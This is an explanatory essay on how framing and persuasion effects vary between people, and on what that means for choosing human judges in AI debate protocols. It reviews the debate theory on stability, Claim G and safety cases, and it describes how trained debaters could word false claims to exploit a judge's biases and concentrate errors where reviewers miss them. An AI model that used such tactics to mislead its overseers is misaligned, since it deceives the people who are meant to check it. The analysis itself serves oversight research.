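# Individual differences in susceptibility to framing and persuasion, and the choice of judges for AI debate

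## How a judge decides an AI debate, and what framing and persuasion are

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts in different words, for example giving a survival rate instead of a death rate. A person's susceptibility is how much their judgment changes when the wording or rhetoric changes but the evidence does not, and it varies widely between people. Psychologists have run experiments on framing since the early 1980s, and their results are now relevant to debate, a method for training AI systems in which two systems argue and a human judge decides which side is right. If the judge's verdict depends on wording, the systems can learn to win through their choice of words.

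One response would be to choose judges carefully. Psychologists already measure several characteristics that might help: need for cognition (the tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking), cognitive reflection (the tendency to check and override a tempting wrong answer), numeracy (the ability to understand and use numbers and probabilities) and domain expertise (trained knowledge of the subject in dispute). Another would be to train the judges.

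### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to check directly. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains the other loses.

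Their example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion has now swung twice, each time because of a new fact. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, even though nobody has listed every consideration about Alaska and Bali. The hope is that two strong opponents will raise the considerations that decide the matter, so that the judge can rely on one short line of argument without hearing all the others.

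The judge's verdicts are the training signal. The agents debate copies of themselves, much as game-playing programs learn Go, and training strengthens whatever wins. To save human time, a second model can learn to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates, but it will then copy the human judges' weaknesses as well as their strengths. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. The scheme depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting, although they also offer an argument from complexity theory in which the judge is a fixed algorithm.

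In their one machine experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had learned to recognize handwritten digits from six visible pixels. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of the time. Debate therefore helped a weak judge a great deal. But while the judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly widely over the digits, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The researchers thought this was probably because the rules let players reveal only nonzero pixels. Even so, it illustrates why a judge's average error rate is an incomplete guide, since debaters look for the cases the judge gets wrong.

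### Two kinds of framing

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, sorted framing effects into types, and two of them matter most here. Risky-choice framing describes a choice between a sure option and a gamble in terms of gains or of losses. Attribute framing describes one property of a thing positively or negatively. (The third type, goal framing, stresses either the benefits of doing something or the costs of not doing it; meta-analyses have found very small effects, mostly not significant.)

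The standard example of risky-choice framing comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students read that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programs. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure option. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first program, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure option. The outcomes are the same in both versions, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die.

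Tversky and Kahneman favor prospect theory as the explanation. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost counts for less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of saving *x* lives is √*x*, and of losing *x* lives −√*x*. Saving 200 for certain is then worth √200 ≈ 14.1, and the gamble ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2, so people would choose the sure option. When the same options are described in terms of deaths, the sure option is worth −√400 = −20 and the gamble ⅔ × −√600 ≈ −16.3, so people would choose the gamble.

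The experiment shows that wording changes the choices of groups, but it provides less evidence about individuals because nobody answered both versions. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, counts roughly a quarter of participants as not showing the effect, but the design cannot really establish that figure. If the two groups were alike, at least half of all respondents would have chosen the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second (72 + 78 − 100 = 50), and between 6% and 50% would have picked the same program both times. To identify people whose choices don't change with the wording, a researcher has to give each person both versions. *Extending decision making competence to special populations* did this in two separate sessions and scored each participant by the difference between the two answers.

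In the simplest example of attribute framing, people are told either that 90% of patients survive the first month after an operation or that 10% die within it. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of research on emergency medicine, gives this example and notes that the first description is more reassuring. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) tested a more detailed version with 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians, who imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read survival rates, in which 90 of 100 people live through surgery and its aftermath and all live through radiation treatment. Others read the equivalent death rates, 10 of 100 for surgery and none for radiation. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports that 18% preferred radiation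 when given survival rates, compared with 44% when given death rates.

This medical problem is easy to confuse with the disease problem because it involves a choice between two treatments, one of them riskier at the start. However, *Numbers do not add up* points out that a positive description draws people towards the risky treatment in the medical problem but towards the safe program in the disease problem. A person's score on one kind of item therefore need not predict their score on the other.

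Researchers disagree about how far framing effects are mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman appeal in their 1986 article to a principle of invariance, under which different descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same choice. Sher and McKenzie argue in their reference entry *Framing Effects* that logically equivalent descriptions can still convey different information. Speakers tend to mention a research team's success rate when the team is generally impressive and its failure rate when it is not, so a listener who takes the hint may be reasoning well. The disease problem also contains a hint of sorts, because "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, while the gamble states both of its outcomes. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, which covers 81 variants of the problem and samples of 906 and 521 people, reports that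 the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on which parts of the outcomes the options state.

The objection is reasonable for ordinary conversation but weaker for a debate, where training selects each side's wording for its effect on the judge. A debater can therefore exploit the judge's habit of reading meaning into a speaker's choice of words, even though that habit is sensible among colleagues.

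Debaters will also do much that these experiments leave out. Kühberger separates equivalency framing, where the descriptions have the same content, from emphasis framing, where they stress different considerations. For example, one politician may present aid to the poor as a humanitarian act and another as a spending problem. Invariance does not apply to emphasis framing, because the considerations differ. AI debaters will presumably use emphasis framing often, and a judge should sometimes change their view in response.

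### Persuasion

Persuasion is broader than framing and covers any change of belief or attitude that a message brings about. A message may persuade by argument quality, meaning that its reasons are true, relevant and strong enough to support the conclusion. It may also persuade by surface cues, such as a confident tone, fluent prose, length, technical vocabulary, the speaker's apparent credentials or an appeal to emotion. Most messages do both. Cues can be useful evidence, since real credentials do go with knowledge, but they mislead when a speaker can produce them without the thing they normally indicate. Irving and colleagues hope that in a well-trained debate, being convincing will mean "revealing subtle arguments or counterpoints rather than misleading salesmanship." They also describe a case where a judge might fall short of this, in which Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and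 one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. Under the rules they intend, exposing one bad argument is enough to beat Bob, but the judge may still believe him because of the emotional point, which Alice did not rebut.

### What it means for a characteristic to moderate an effect

A moderator is a characteristic that the size of an effect depends on. If numeracy moderates framing, the same change of wording affects people with high numeracy differently from people with low numeracy. The table gives invented figures for the percentage of judges in two groups who rule for a debater whose case relies on a forecasting method. The method is described either as right in 75% of cases or as wrong in 25%.

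| Group | "Right in 75%" | "Wrong in 25%" | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| High scorers | 60 | 55 | 5 |

The wording moves the low scorers by 25 points and the high scorers by 5. The interaction is the difference between those differences, 25 − 5 = 20 points. In a regression it is the coefficient on a product term. Let *F* be 1 for the positive wording and 0 for the negative, and *G* be 1 for low scorers and 0 for high scorers. Then

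percentage = 55 + 5*F* − 10*G* + 20*FG*

reproduces all four cells, and the 20 is the moderation. Had the low scorers given 80 and 75, they would have favored this debater more than the high scorers did under either wording, yet both groups would have shifted by 5 points and there would be no moderation at all. A group's general leaning and its susceptibility are separate quantities.

Interactions are also harder to detect than plain effects. With 100 judges in each cell, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is about 5 points for the average shift across both groups and about 10 points for the interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average shift takes four times as many people. A small study that finds no moderation may therefore have had little chance of finding any. Tversky and Kahneman claim no moderation on the medical problem,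 reporting that the framing effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

### Accuracy, consistency and resistance

A judge is accurate when their verdicts are right. A judge is consistent, or has verdict stability, when they give the same verdict on the same evidence and reasoning, however these are worded. A judge is resistant when arguments, even good ones, rarely change their mind.

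Suppose a judge hears 100 debates, each in two wordings, and always rules for whoever spoke first. If the order of speakers is the same in both wordings and the honest debater speaks first in half the debates, this judge is perfectly consistent, impossible to persuade and right in 50 of the 100 debates. The judge would appear highly resistant on a test of susceptibility but would be useless in debate, because the debaters would learn that nothing they say affects the ruling.

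A judge's accuracy limits how inconsistent he can be. When a question has two possible answers, verdicts on two wordings can differ only if one of them is wrong, so a judge who errs 10% of the time under each wording can contradict himself in at most 20% of cases. But a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate, because one with a firm false belief can give the same wrong answer under both wordings of every question that touches on it.

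Debate needs judges who can change their minds. Irving and colleagues ask whether people will be "convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments," and they worry about belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They also say that debate is not working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end. A proper test would therefore change the wording alone in some versions of a debate and the evidence in others, and look for judges who respond only to the changes in evidence. Most framing experiments change only the wording, so a low susceptibility score could reflect either discernment or stubbornness.

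### Whether good judges can be found or made

The 2018 proposal listed possible remedies for weak judging, including majority votes, tests to identify better judges, clearer instructions and teaching. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, turned that list into a research program. They expected debate to amplify judges' strengths and weaknesses. A judge who gives up biases when a debater exposes them could reach better answers than they would alone, while one who welcomes support for a bias could reach worse ones. Debate would then work above some threshold of judging ability and fail below it. They offered the threshold only as an intuition, and added that it might vary widely between questions.

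Irving and Askell hoped to find, train or assemble "superjudges", using forecasting as their model. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had identified amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and who kept their advantage over years. Practice improved their forecasts, and brief training in probability still helped ordinary forecasters one or two years later. Irving and Askell suggested comparing a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, people with more time to think, or known experts, but warned that any such filter might bias the choice of judges. They also distinguished skill in judging arguments from knowledge of the subject, reasoning that expertise often doesn't transfer between domains and that the ability to evaluate arguments might transfer better.

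They acknowledged a weakness in the analogy. Tetlock could identify good forecasters because forecasts eventually come true or false, but debate is meant for questions with no independent source of truth. Researchers can test judges on questions whose answers the judges don't know but the researchers do. They must then assume that people who judge well on those questions will also judge well where nobody can check. Irving and Askell wrote that if judging ability does not transfer even between familiar domains, there is little reason to expect it to hold up against the unfamiliar arguments of highly capable AI debaters.

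## What debate theory assumes about stability

Irving and Askell guess that debate works when judges are above some threshold of ability. Mathematical results partly parallel this guess. Theorists have designed debate rules under which honesty is provably the better strategy, and each proof assumes a limit on how much damage small errors can do.

These proofs represent the judge as a human oracle, a function that takes a question and returns an answer, possibly at random. The debaters break a large claim into smaller and smaller sub-claims until they reach ones simple enough for a person to judge, called leaves. The oracle answers questions about leaves, and in the proofs, its answers count as correct by definition.

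### The Lipschitz condition in doubly-efficient debate

In the 2018 proposal, the honest debater might need unlimited computing power to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a protocol that an honest debater can follow with limited computing power. One debater, Alice, writes out each step of her argument. The other, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and human raters judge only that step.

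An example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because she thinks it has a clear methodological flaw, and she must predict what share of raters would agree. Suppose she predicts three quarters. If Bob objects, raters say whether they agree, and Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to three quarters.

Small changes in the raters' answers can add up over a long argument. Suppose a conclusion holds only if raters say yes at each of 1,000 steps. If the chance of a yes at each step falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance of reaching the conclusion falls from 100% to 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The Lipschitz condition puts a limit on this. Let *M* be the computation, meaning the plan of work together with the points at which it calls on human judgment. Let *O* be the oracle and *O′* any other oracle. Then *M* is *K*-Lipschitz at *O*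 if

max over inputs *x* of |P(*M* outputs yes on *x* using *O*) − P(*M* outputs yes on *x* using *O′*)| < *K* × max over questions *z* of |P(*O*(*z*) = yes) − P(*O′*(*z*) = yes)|.

This condition means that if no single answer changes by more than some amount, the conclusion changes by less than *K* times that amount. Every computation meets the condition for some *K* roughly proportional to its number of steps, so it is useful only when *K* is much smaller than that. The number of human judgments the protocol needs grows with *K*², so a computation ten times as sensitive needs a hundred times as many.

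The condition applies to framing if *O* stands for raters who see neutral wording and *O′* for raters who see slanted wording. If the slant moves no answer by more than 5 percentage points and *K* is 2, the conclusion moves by less than 10 points. If *K* is 20, the limit is 100 points, so the condition offers no protection.

Alice has to predict how raters will answer the question as worded, so the protocol doesn't treat a framing effect as an error. If slanted wording raises their agreement from 60% to 75%, then 75% is the correct prediction. The theorem guarantees that the conclusion follows from the raters' judgments, even if those judgments are poor.

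The proof also treats each answer as an independent random draw, so the verifier can reduce chance error by asking again. Asking again doesn't help if the raters are usually wrong about a question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left as an open problem whether debate could still work if the oracle answered some subset of questions incorrectly.

### Stability in prover-estimator debate

Writing out a complete argument takes a lot of work. Recursive debate takes less because the debaters expand only one branch of the argument at a time, but it is vulnerable to the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a large number is the product of two primes, and Alice falsely claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that a factor exists, but neither can find it. Bob therefore knows that one of Alice's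 sub-claims is false but can't say which.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced a protocol meant to deal with this. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each one, so he can express doubt without locating the flaw. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that sub-claim down. She earns a reward for correctly identifying the direction of an inconsistency between Bob's estimates from one round to the next. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

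This gives Bob a new way to cheat. Suppose Alice has an honest argument that needs all 99 of its sub-claims to be true. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that he has no idea which. He then gives each sub-claim a probability of 98/99, or about 99%, and the whole claim a probability of zero. His estimate for the whole claim is completely wrong, but his estimate for each sub-claim is off by only about one percentage point, so Alice has almost nothing to expose.

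The theorem therefore asks for a stable decomposition, a breakdown whose combined answer doesn't depend on such small errors. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, define it as follows. Let *z* be the list of correct answers to the sub-claims, and let *D* be the rule that combines them into an answer to the larger claim. Now consider any random process that produces a list *z′* in which each individual answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0 and every such process,

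P(*D*(*z′*) ≠ *D*(*z*)) ≤ ρ × ε.

The phrase "every such process" matters because it covers errors that tend to occur together. An earlier version of the definition used conditional probabilities, which led to a mistake in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected the mistake.

If an honest Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol may reject her true claim. Instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because Bob can still keep her average reward low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a requirement for usefulness rather than safety. They expect it to hold when many pieces of uncertain evidence support a conclusion, as in empirical science. They expect it to fail for mathematical proofs, but debaters might hand those to proof-checking software instead.

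The guarantee for trained debaters is still demanding. Guaranteeing that Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly requires stability to fail on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of them, where *d* is the number of levels in the breakdown. For ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, stability can fail on at most one question in 25,600, and the guaranteed accuracy is 95%. Alice must also know the answers to her own sub-claims with the same reliability.

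### Fractional block sensitivity and the majority vote

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, state the condition in a way that is easier to calculate. Call a set of sub-claims a sensitive block if reversing all of their answers would reverse the combined answer. Give each sub-claim *i* a weight *t_i* of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight:

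ρ = min Σ *t_i*, subject to *t_i* ≥ 0 and Σ over *i* in *B* of *t_i* ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a decomposition is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most ρ.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so she must have misreported at least 17 of the 66. Every sensitive block therefore contains at least 17 of the 66. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 satisfies the constraint, for a total of 66/17 ≈ 3.9. (Li and colleagues work with proportions instead of whole papers and get exactly 4.) Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which ones Alice misreported, and have about a one in four chance of finding a misreported paper.

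If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, she loses the majority if even one of those 50 does not. Each of the 50 then needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. If her claim requires all 99 sub-claims to be true, ρ is 99.

In the protocol Li and colleagues propose, Bob calculates ρ, and Alice loses immediately if it exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random in proportion to the weights, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. At each level, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of following a false sub-claim. Over *d* levels, a single debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The table gives figures for three levels.

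| Breakdown into 99 sub-claims | ρ | ρ³ | Debates for a 95% chance of exposing a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 66 said to be true | 4 | 64 | about 190 |
| Majority vote, 50 said to be true | 50 | 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| All 99 needed | 99 | 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

A full search of the tree would cover *q^d* leaves, where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each step, which here gives 99³ = 970,299. The stable majority vote reduces this to 64, the close vote reduces it much less, and the argument that needs every sub-claim does not reduce it at all.

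Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask the judge questions. When every step has sensitivity of at least ρ and all the leaf questions differ, a checker that is right 90% of the time needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d answers. That is about 50 answers in the first row of the table and 100,000 in the second. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses one prover instead of two debaters, and one of its results similarly assumes that the outcome does not change if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are corrupted. Li and colleagues classify this assumption as a special case of bounded sensitivity.

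### What a change of wording does to a decomposition

The conditions so far mostly concern how a claim is built from smaller ones, whereas framing changes the answers people give to the smaller claims. A careful judge and a gullible one could read debates with the same value of ρ, so a low ρ doesn't show which of them was judging. In a forum comment, Irving makes a related distinction about the full computation, in which people judge every branch and nobody takes shortcuts. Whether that computation gives safe answers even when slightly disturbed is a separate question from whether debate training reproduces it. Systematic human bias can ruin the full computation whether or not debate training reproduces it.

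A stable decomposition gives some protection against bad answers at the leaves, but how much depends on how the errors are arranged. Suppose a judge answers all 99 sub-claims, and slanted wording gives each true one a 5% chance of being misjudged. The table gives the chance that the combined answer is wrong.

| How the errors occur | Majority vote, 66 of 99 true | All 99 needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of one another | about 2 in 100 million | 99.4% |
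| All true sub-claims misjudged together, one time in 20 | 5% | 5% |
| In the most damaging arrangement | 19% | 100% |

Independent errors almost never change the majority vote, because on average only about 3 of the 66 true sub-claims fail, and 17 would have to. Correlated errors are much more dangerous. In the worst case, 17 randomly chosen sub-claims fail together 19% of the time, even though each one still fails only 5% of the time. This is the most the stability condition allows, since 66/17 × 5% ≈ 19%. Independent errors alone are nearly certain to overturn the argument that needs every sub-claim.

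A wording trick is likely to cause correlated errors. If a judge distrusts any study described by its failure rate, a debater can describe every study that way. Once the trick works on 17 of the 66 true sub-claims, the majority changes, however stable the decomposition looked. A shift common to all the sub-claims is therefore worse for a majority vote than random noise of the same size.

Theorists have had the same problem with correlated evidence. The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate obtained stability from majority votes over independent pieces of evidence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post whose author says no specialist has checked it, points out that the designers admitted they could not verify this independence by asking the oracle. The 2026 definition covers correlated errors, but debaters still have to find decompositions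 that satisfy it.

In practice the judge doesn't answer all 99 questions either, because each debate follows one path and ends at one leaf. If the judge gets 5% of leaf questions wrong at random in the protocol of Li and colleagues, with ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice loses 5% of her debates. A dishonest Alice whose false claims turn up in only one debate in 64 loses about 6.4%. It is still possible to tell these rates apart with 95% confidence, but it takes roughly 3,000 debates instead of 190.

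If the dishonest Alice can word her false leaves so that the judge accepts them, she loses only when the judge wrongly rejects a true leaf, which happens in about 4.9% of her debates. She then does slightly better than the honest Alice, and running more debates only makes the difference clearer. Alice is well placed to choose such wording because she writes the sub-claims.

### Claim G and the questions judges actually receive

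Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, puts the assumption about people directly into the theory. He writes the human oracle as *H*: *X* → Δ*Y*, a function from questions to probability distributions over answers. Claim G is that *H* is wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions drawn from a distribution μ:

P over *x* ~ μ of (*H*(*x*) is wrong) ≤ ε.

The claim limits the number of errors but not where they occur. Irving wants assumptions of this kind to be plausible in advance, testable by experiment and useful in proofs, so developing them is a joint project for cognitive scientists and theorists.

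He also describes a protocol that could tolerate such errors. Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may rewrite the oracle's answers to any set of questions that covers no more than an ε-fraction of μ. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such rewriting. Suppose μ gives equal weight to the 99 sub-claims above and ε is 5%. Bob can then rewrite four answers, which is enough to overturn the 50-paper majority and any claim that needs all 99, but not the 66-paper majority.

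Bob's set of questions could be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Cliff starts afresh each time so that he can't adapt his answers, and the protocol samples questions from μ to check that he isn't rejecting too many.

The argument now depends on which distribution of questions μ represents. It could be the natural distribution, meaning the questions people ordinarily receive, or the induced distribution, meaning the questions that reach the judge once trained debaters are playing to win. Irving warns that these could be extremely different. If people are wrong about 1% of a million ordinary questions, debaters who learned to steer towards those 10,000 could make the judge wrong nearly every time. The liars in the 2018 digit experiment did something similar on a small scale by concentrating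 on 8s and 9s. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly predicts that optimization pressure will concentrate the mistakes in AI agents' research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Measuring errors against the natural distribution also puts an honest Alice at a disadvantage. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai imagines replacing the human with an oracle that knows whether any computer program eventually stops. If Bob is allowed to change a small fraction of the oracle's answers about all programs, he can change every answer relevant to the program under debate. In the example of a million questions, a 1% allowance lets him change 10,000 answers, while the debate might involve only 99 questions.

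Researchers can observe the induced distribution by recording the questions that trained debaters ask. Measuring how often judges get those questions wrong is harder. Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε when many of the important questions have no known answers. A commenter offered two partial solutions. In some cases, larger teams with more expertise and time can produce better answers, which researchers can compare with ordinary verdicts. Otherwise, researchers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. The commenter conceded that this second method sets ε by what is competitive instead of by what is safe. It finds how much human error the protocol can tolerate while still making progress, which may be less than judges actually make.

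### Random and systematic error in the safety case sketch

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system can be used safely in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They expect random errors by judges to "wash out over the course of training" and worry only about systematic errors, which a judge makes repeatedly in the same direction.

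Suppose a framing effect lowers the share of judges who answer a question correctly from 70% with neutral wording to 45% with slanted wording, and their errors are otherwise independent. With neutral wording, a majority vote of 101 judges is almost always right. With slanted wording, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, compared with 45% for a single judge. Adding judges reduces random error but does not remove the bias from the slanted wording, so the majority becomes more reliably wrong.

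The sketch makes two claims about systematic error: human judgments must not depart too far from reality, and the model that imitates human judges in most of the debates must not depart too far from those judgments. To support the first claim, Buhl and colleagues suggest running trial debates and comparing the results with known answers in fields such as mathematics. They note that the results may not carry over to questions nobody can check. On those questions, researchers can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones, and nobody knows what level of systematic error would be low enough.

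They treat stability as a separate claim, that small changes in the probabilities going into the full computation won't change its outcome, and they leave its evidence box blank. They also identify a wording problem that better judges might not solve. A debater could define a term differently in different sub-claims, and someone who reads only one leaf couldn't notice. Protocols that cross-examine separate copies of a debater can catch this inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate can't.

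Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be "one of the most challenging parts of this safety case." They suggest giving judges better tools, choosing the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. They also restrict the system to research questions that don't involve value judgments, hoping that people are less biased about those. In his forum comment, Irving is less reassuring about this area and observes that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

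### What a judge would have to satisfy

The theorems have implications for truth only if the human answers they take as correct are correct, or wrong so rarely that the errors don't change the result of the decomposition. As a rough guide, the stability condition implies that if each leaf answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the claim one level up is wrong with probability at most ρε, and a claim *d* levels up with probability at most ρ^d × ε. With ρ = 4 and three levels, keeping this limit below 10% requires ε ≤ 0.1/64, or about one wrong leaf in 640. With ρ = 50, it requires one in 1.25 million. These are worst-case figures. If the errors were independent, the 66-paper majority could tolerate far more of them, but debaters who choose the wording have a strong incentive to make errors coincide.

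The error rate must hold on the induced distribution, for whatever wording the debaters choose. This includes verdict stability. Let *w* and *w′* be two wordings of the same leaf question. If the judge errs with probability at most ε under either wording, then

|P(*H*(*w*) = yes) − P(*H*(*w′*) = yes)| ≤ ε.

This provides a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If a change of wording moves the proportion of yes verdicts by 10 points, then in at least 10% of cases the judges are wrong under one wording or the other. The test can only reveal failures, since a consistent judge may still be wrong.

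The 10% target above allows a shift of less than 0.2 points. Switching from survival rates to death rates in the lung cancer problem moved choices by 26 points. That figure doesn't carry over directly to debate, because the problem asked for a preference rather than a correct answer. Debate experiments have measured shifts in verdicts directly. But the gap is wide enough that selecting the less susceptible members of an ordinary population might not close it, and a screening test would have to identify people whose verdicts hardly move.

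## Whether susceptibility is a measurable trait

A screening test for judges works only if susceptibility is a trait. Someone whose choice changes when a medical problem is reworded should also be more likely than others to change their answer when a question about investments or scientific studies is reworded, and this difference should persist for months. Otherwise a candidate's score on one set of problems is a poor guide to how they will judge the next debate. Framing effects are easy to reproduce in groups. For the disease problem, Kühberger puts the difference between the two versions at about 0.6 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-sized effect. Measuring the effect in one person has proved much harder.

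### Showing people one version or both

In the classic disease experiment, each participant reads only one version of the problem (a between-subjects design), so the experiment cannot measure an individual's susceptibility. Someone who picks the sure option after reading that it will save 200 people may have been influenced by the wording, or may dislike gambles and would have picked it under either wording. Researchers can still test whether a characteristic moderates the framing effect, but they learn only how susceptible people who score high on that characteristic are on average, not which of them the wording influenced.

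Studies of cognitive ability give little reason to think that clever people are less susceptible to framing. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many biases, including framing effects, were uncorrelated with cognitive ability, although ability did predict resistance to some others, such as belief bias. The British Psychological Society's article on this research, *What intelligence tests miss*, specifies that framing is independent of intelligence in between-subjects designs. A smaller experiment with 86 people, *Memory reflected in our decisions* (Corbin, McElroy and Black, 2010), found clear framing effects in those with high working memory capacity but none in those with low capacity. With so few participants, this difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

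Scoring individuals requires a within-subjects design, in which everyone answers both versions. But people may recognize the second version and repeat their first answer. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) note in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* that researchers try to prevent this by placing the versions far apart in a questionnaire or waiting as long as a week between them, but that the effect is still consistently weaker than when different people read the two versions.

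Ability matters more when each person answers both versions of a problem. *Formalizing Risky Choice with a Logistic Model of Fuzzy Trace Theory* (Broniatowski and Reyna, 2015) cites Stanovich and West among the evidence that people with higher cognitive ability more often notice that the two problems are related and reconcile their answers. Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, shows the same pattern. *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (LeBoeuf and Shafir, 2003) found that people high in this trait were no less influenced by the first version they read, but were more consistent across the two.

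A within-subjects score therefore combines two abilities: resisting the pull of a wording, and noticing that one has already answered the same question in a different wording. Which ability a judge needs depends on the debate. If Bob says that a method is wrong in 25% of cases, Alice can reply that it is right in 75%, and a judge who is good at spotting equivalent descriptions will benefit. But in protocols where raters see a single step of an argument, they may read only one wording. A high within-subjects score could then be misleading, because the judge would have no other wording to compare it with.

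### The Resistance to Framing scale

The most widely used test of individual susceptibility is the Resistance to Framing scale. It is one of seven tests in the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery, which Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff published in 2007. The scale has 14 pairs of problems, seven on risky choices and seven on attributes, about subjects such as diseases, investments, taxes and ground beef. Participants answer each problem on a six-point scale, for instance from "definitely would choose A" to "definitely would choose B." They answer one version of every problem, do something else, and then answer the other version. The score is the average absolute difference between the two answers, so a lower score means greater resistance.

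Early results were fairly encouraging. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, reports that the 2007 study found a reliability of 0.62 for the framing scale. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people rather than chance, and researchers often want at least 0.7. Scores on the battery also predicted how often people reported bad life events that suggested poor decisions. When people retook the tests, however, their two scores correlated at only about 0.5.

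The first thorough examination of the framing scale was much less favorable. Geiger, Vintr and Rachev (2022), in *A reassessment of the Resistance to Framing scale*, analyzed answers from 245 students in Bulgaria and 261 in North America, who completed the two versions about ten minutes apart. They estimated the scale's reliability at 0.46 in Bulgaria and 0.51 in North America, which means that about half of the variation in scores was noise.

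Students who shifted on one item were hardly more likely to shift on another. The correlation between the disease problem and a cancer treatment problem was 0.03 in Bulgaria and 0.06 in North America. The disease problem correlated more strongly with the stock investment problem, at 0.14 and 0.31, but most correlations between items were small and not statistically significant. If susceptibility were a strong general trait, nearly all the correlations would be clearly positive.

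The items also did not fall into two clear groups. Geiger and colleagues tested one statistical model with a single susceptibility trait and another with separate traits for risky-choice and attribute framing. Both fitted the Bulgarian data, and the two-trait model fitted the North American data. But such models can fit well simply because the items are weakly correlated, so the researchers drew no conclusion about which was right. The seven attribute items, scored on their own, had a reliability of only about 0.35 in each country.

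In an exploratory analysis of the Bulgarian answers, Geiger and colleagues found that the scale measured high susceptibility fairly precisely but low susceptibility poorly. The scale could therefore help to exclude the most suggestible candidates for judge, but meeting the strict error rates in debate theory requires telling good candidates from excellent ones.

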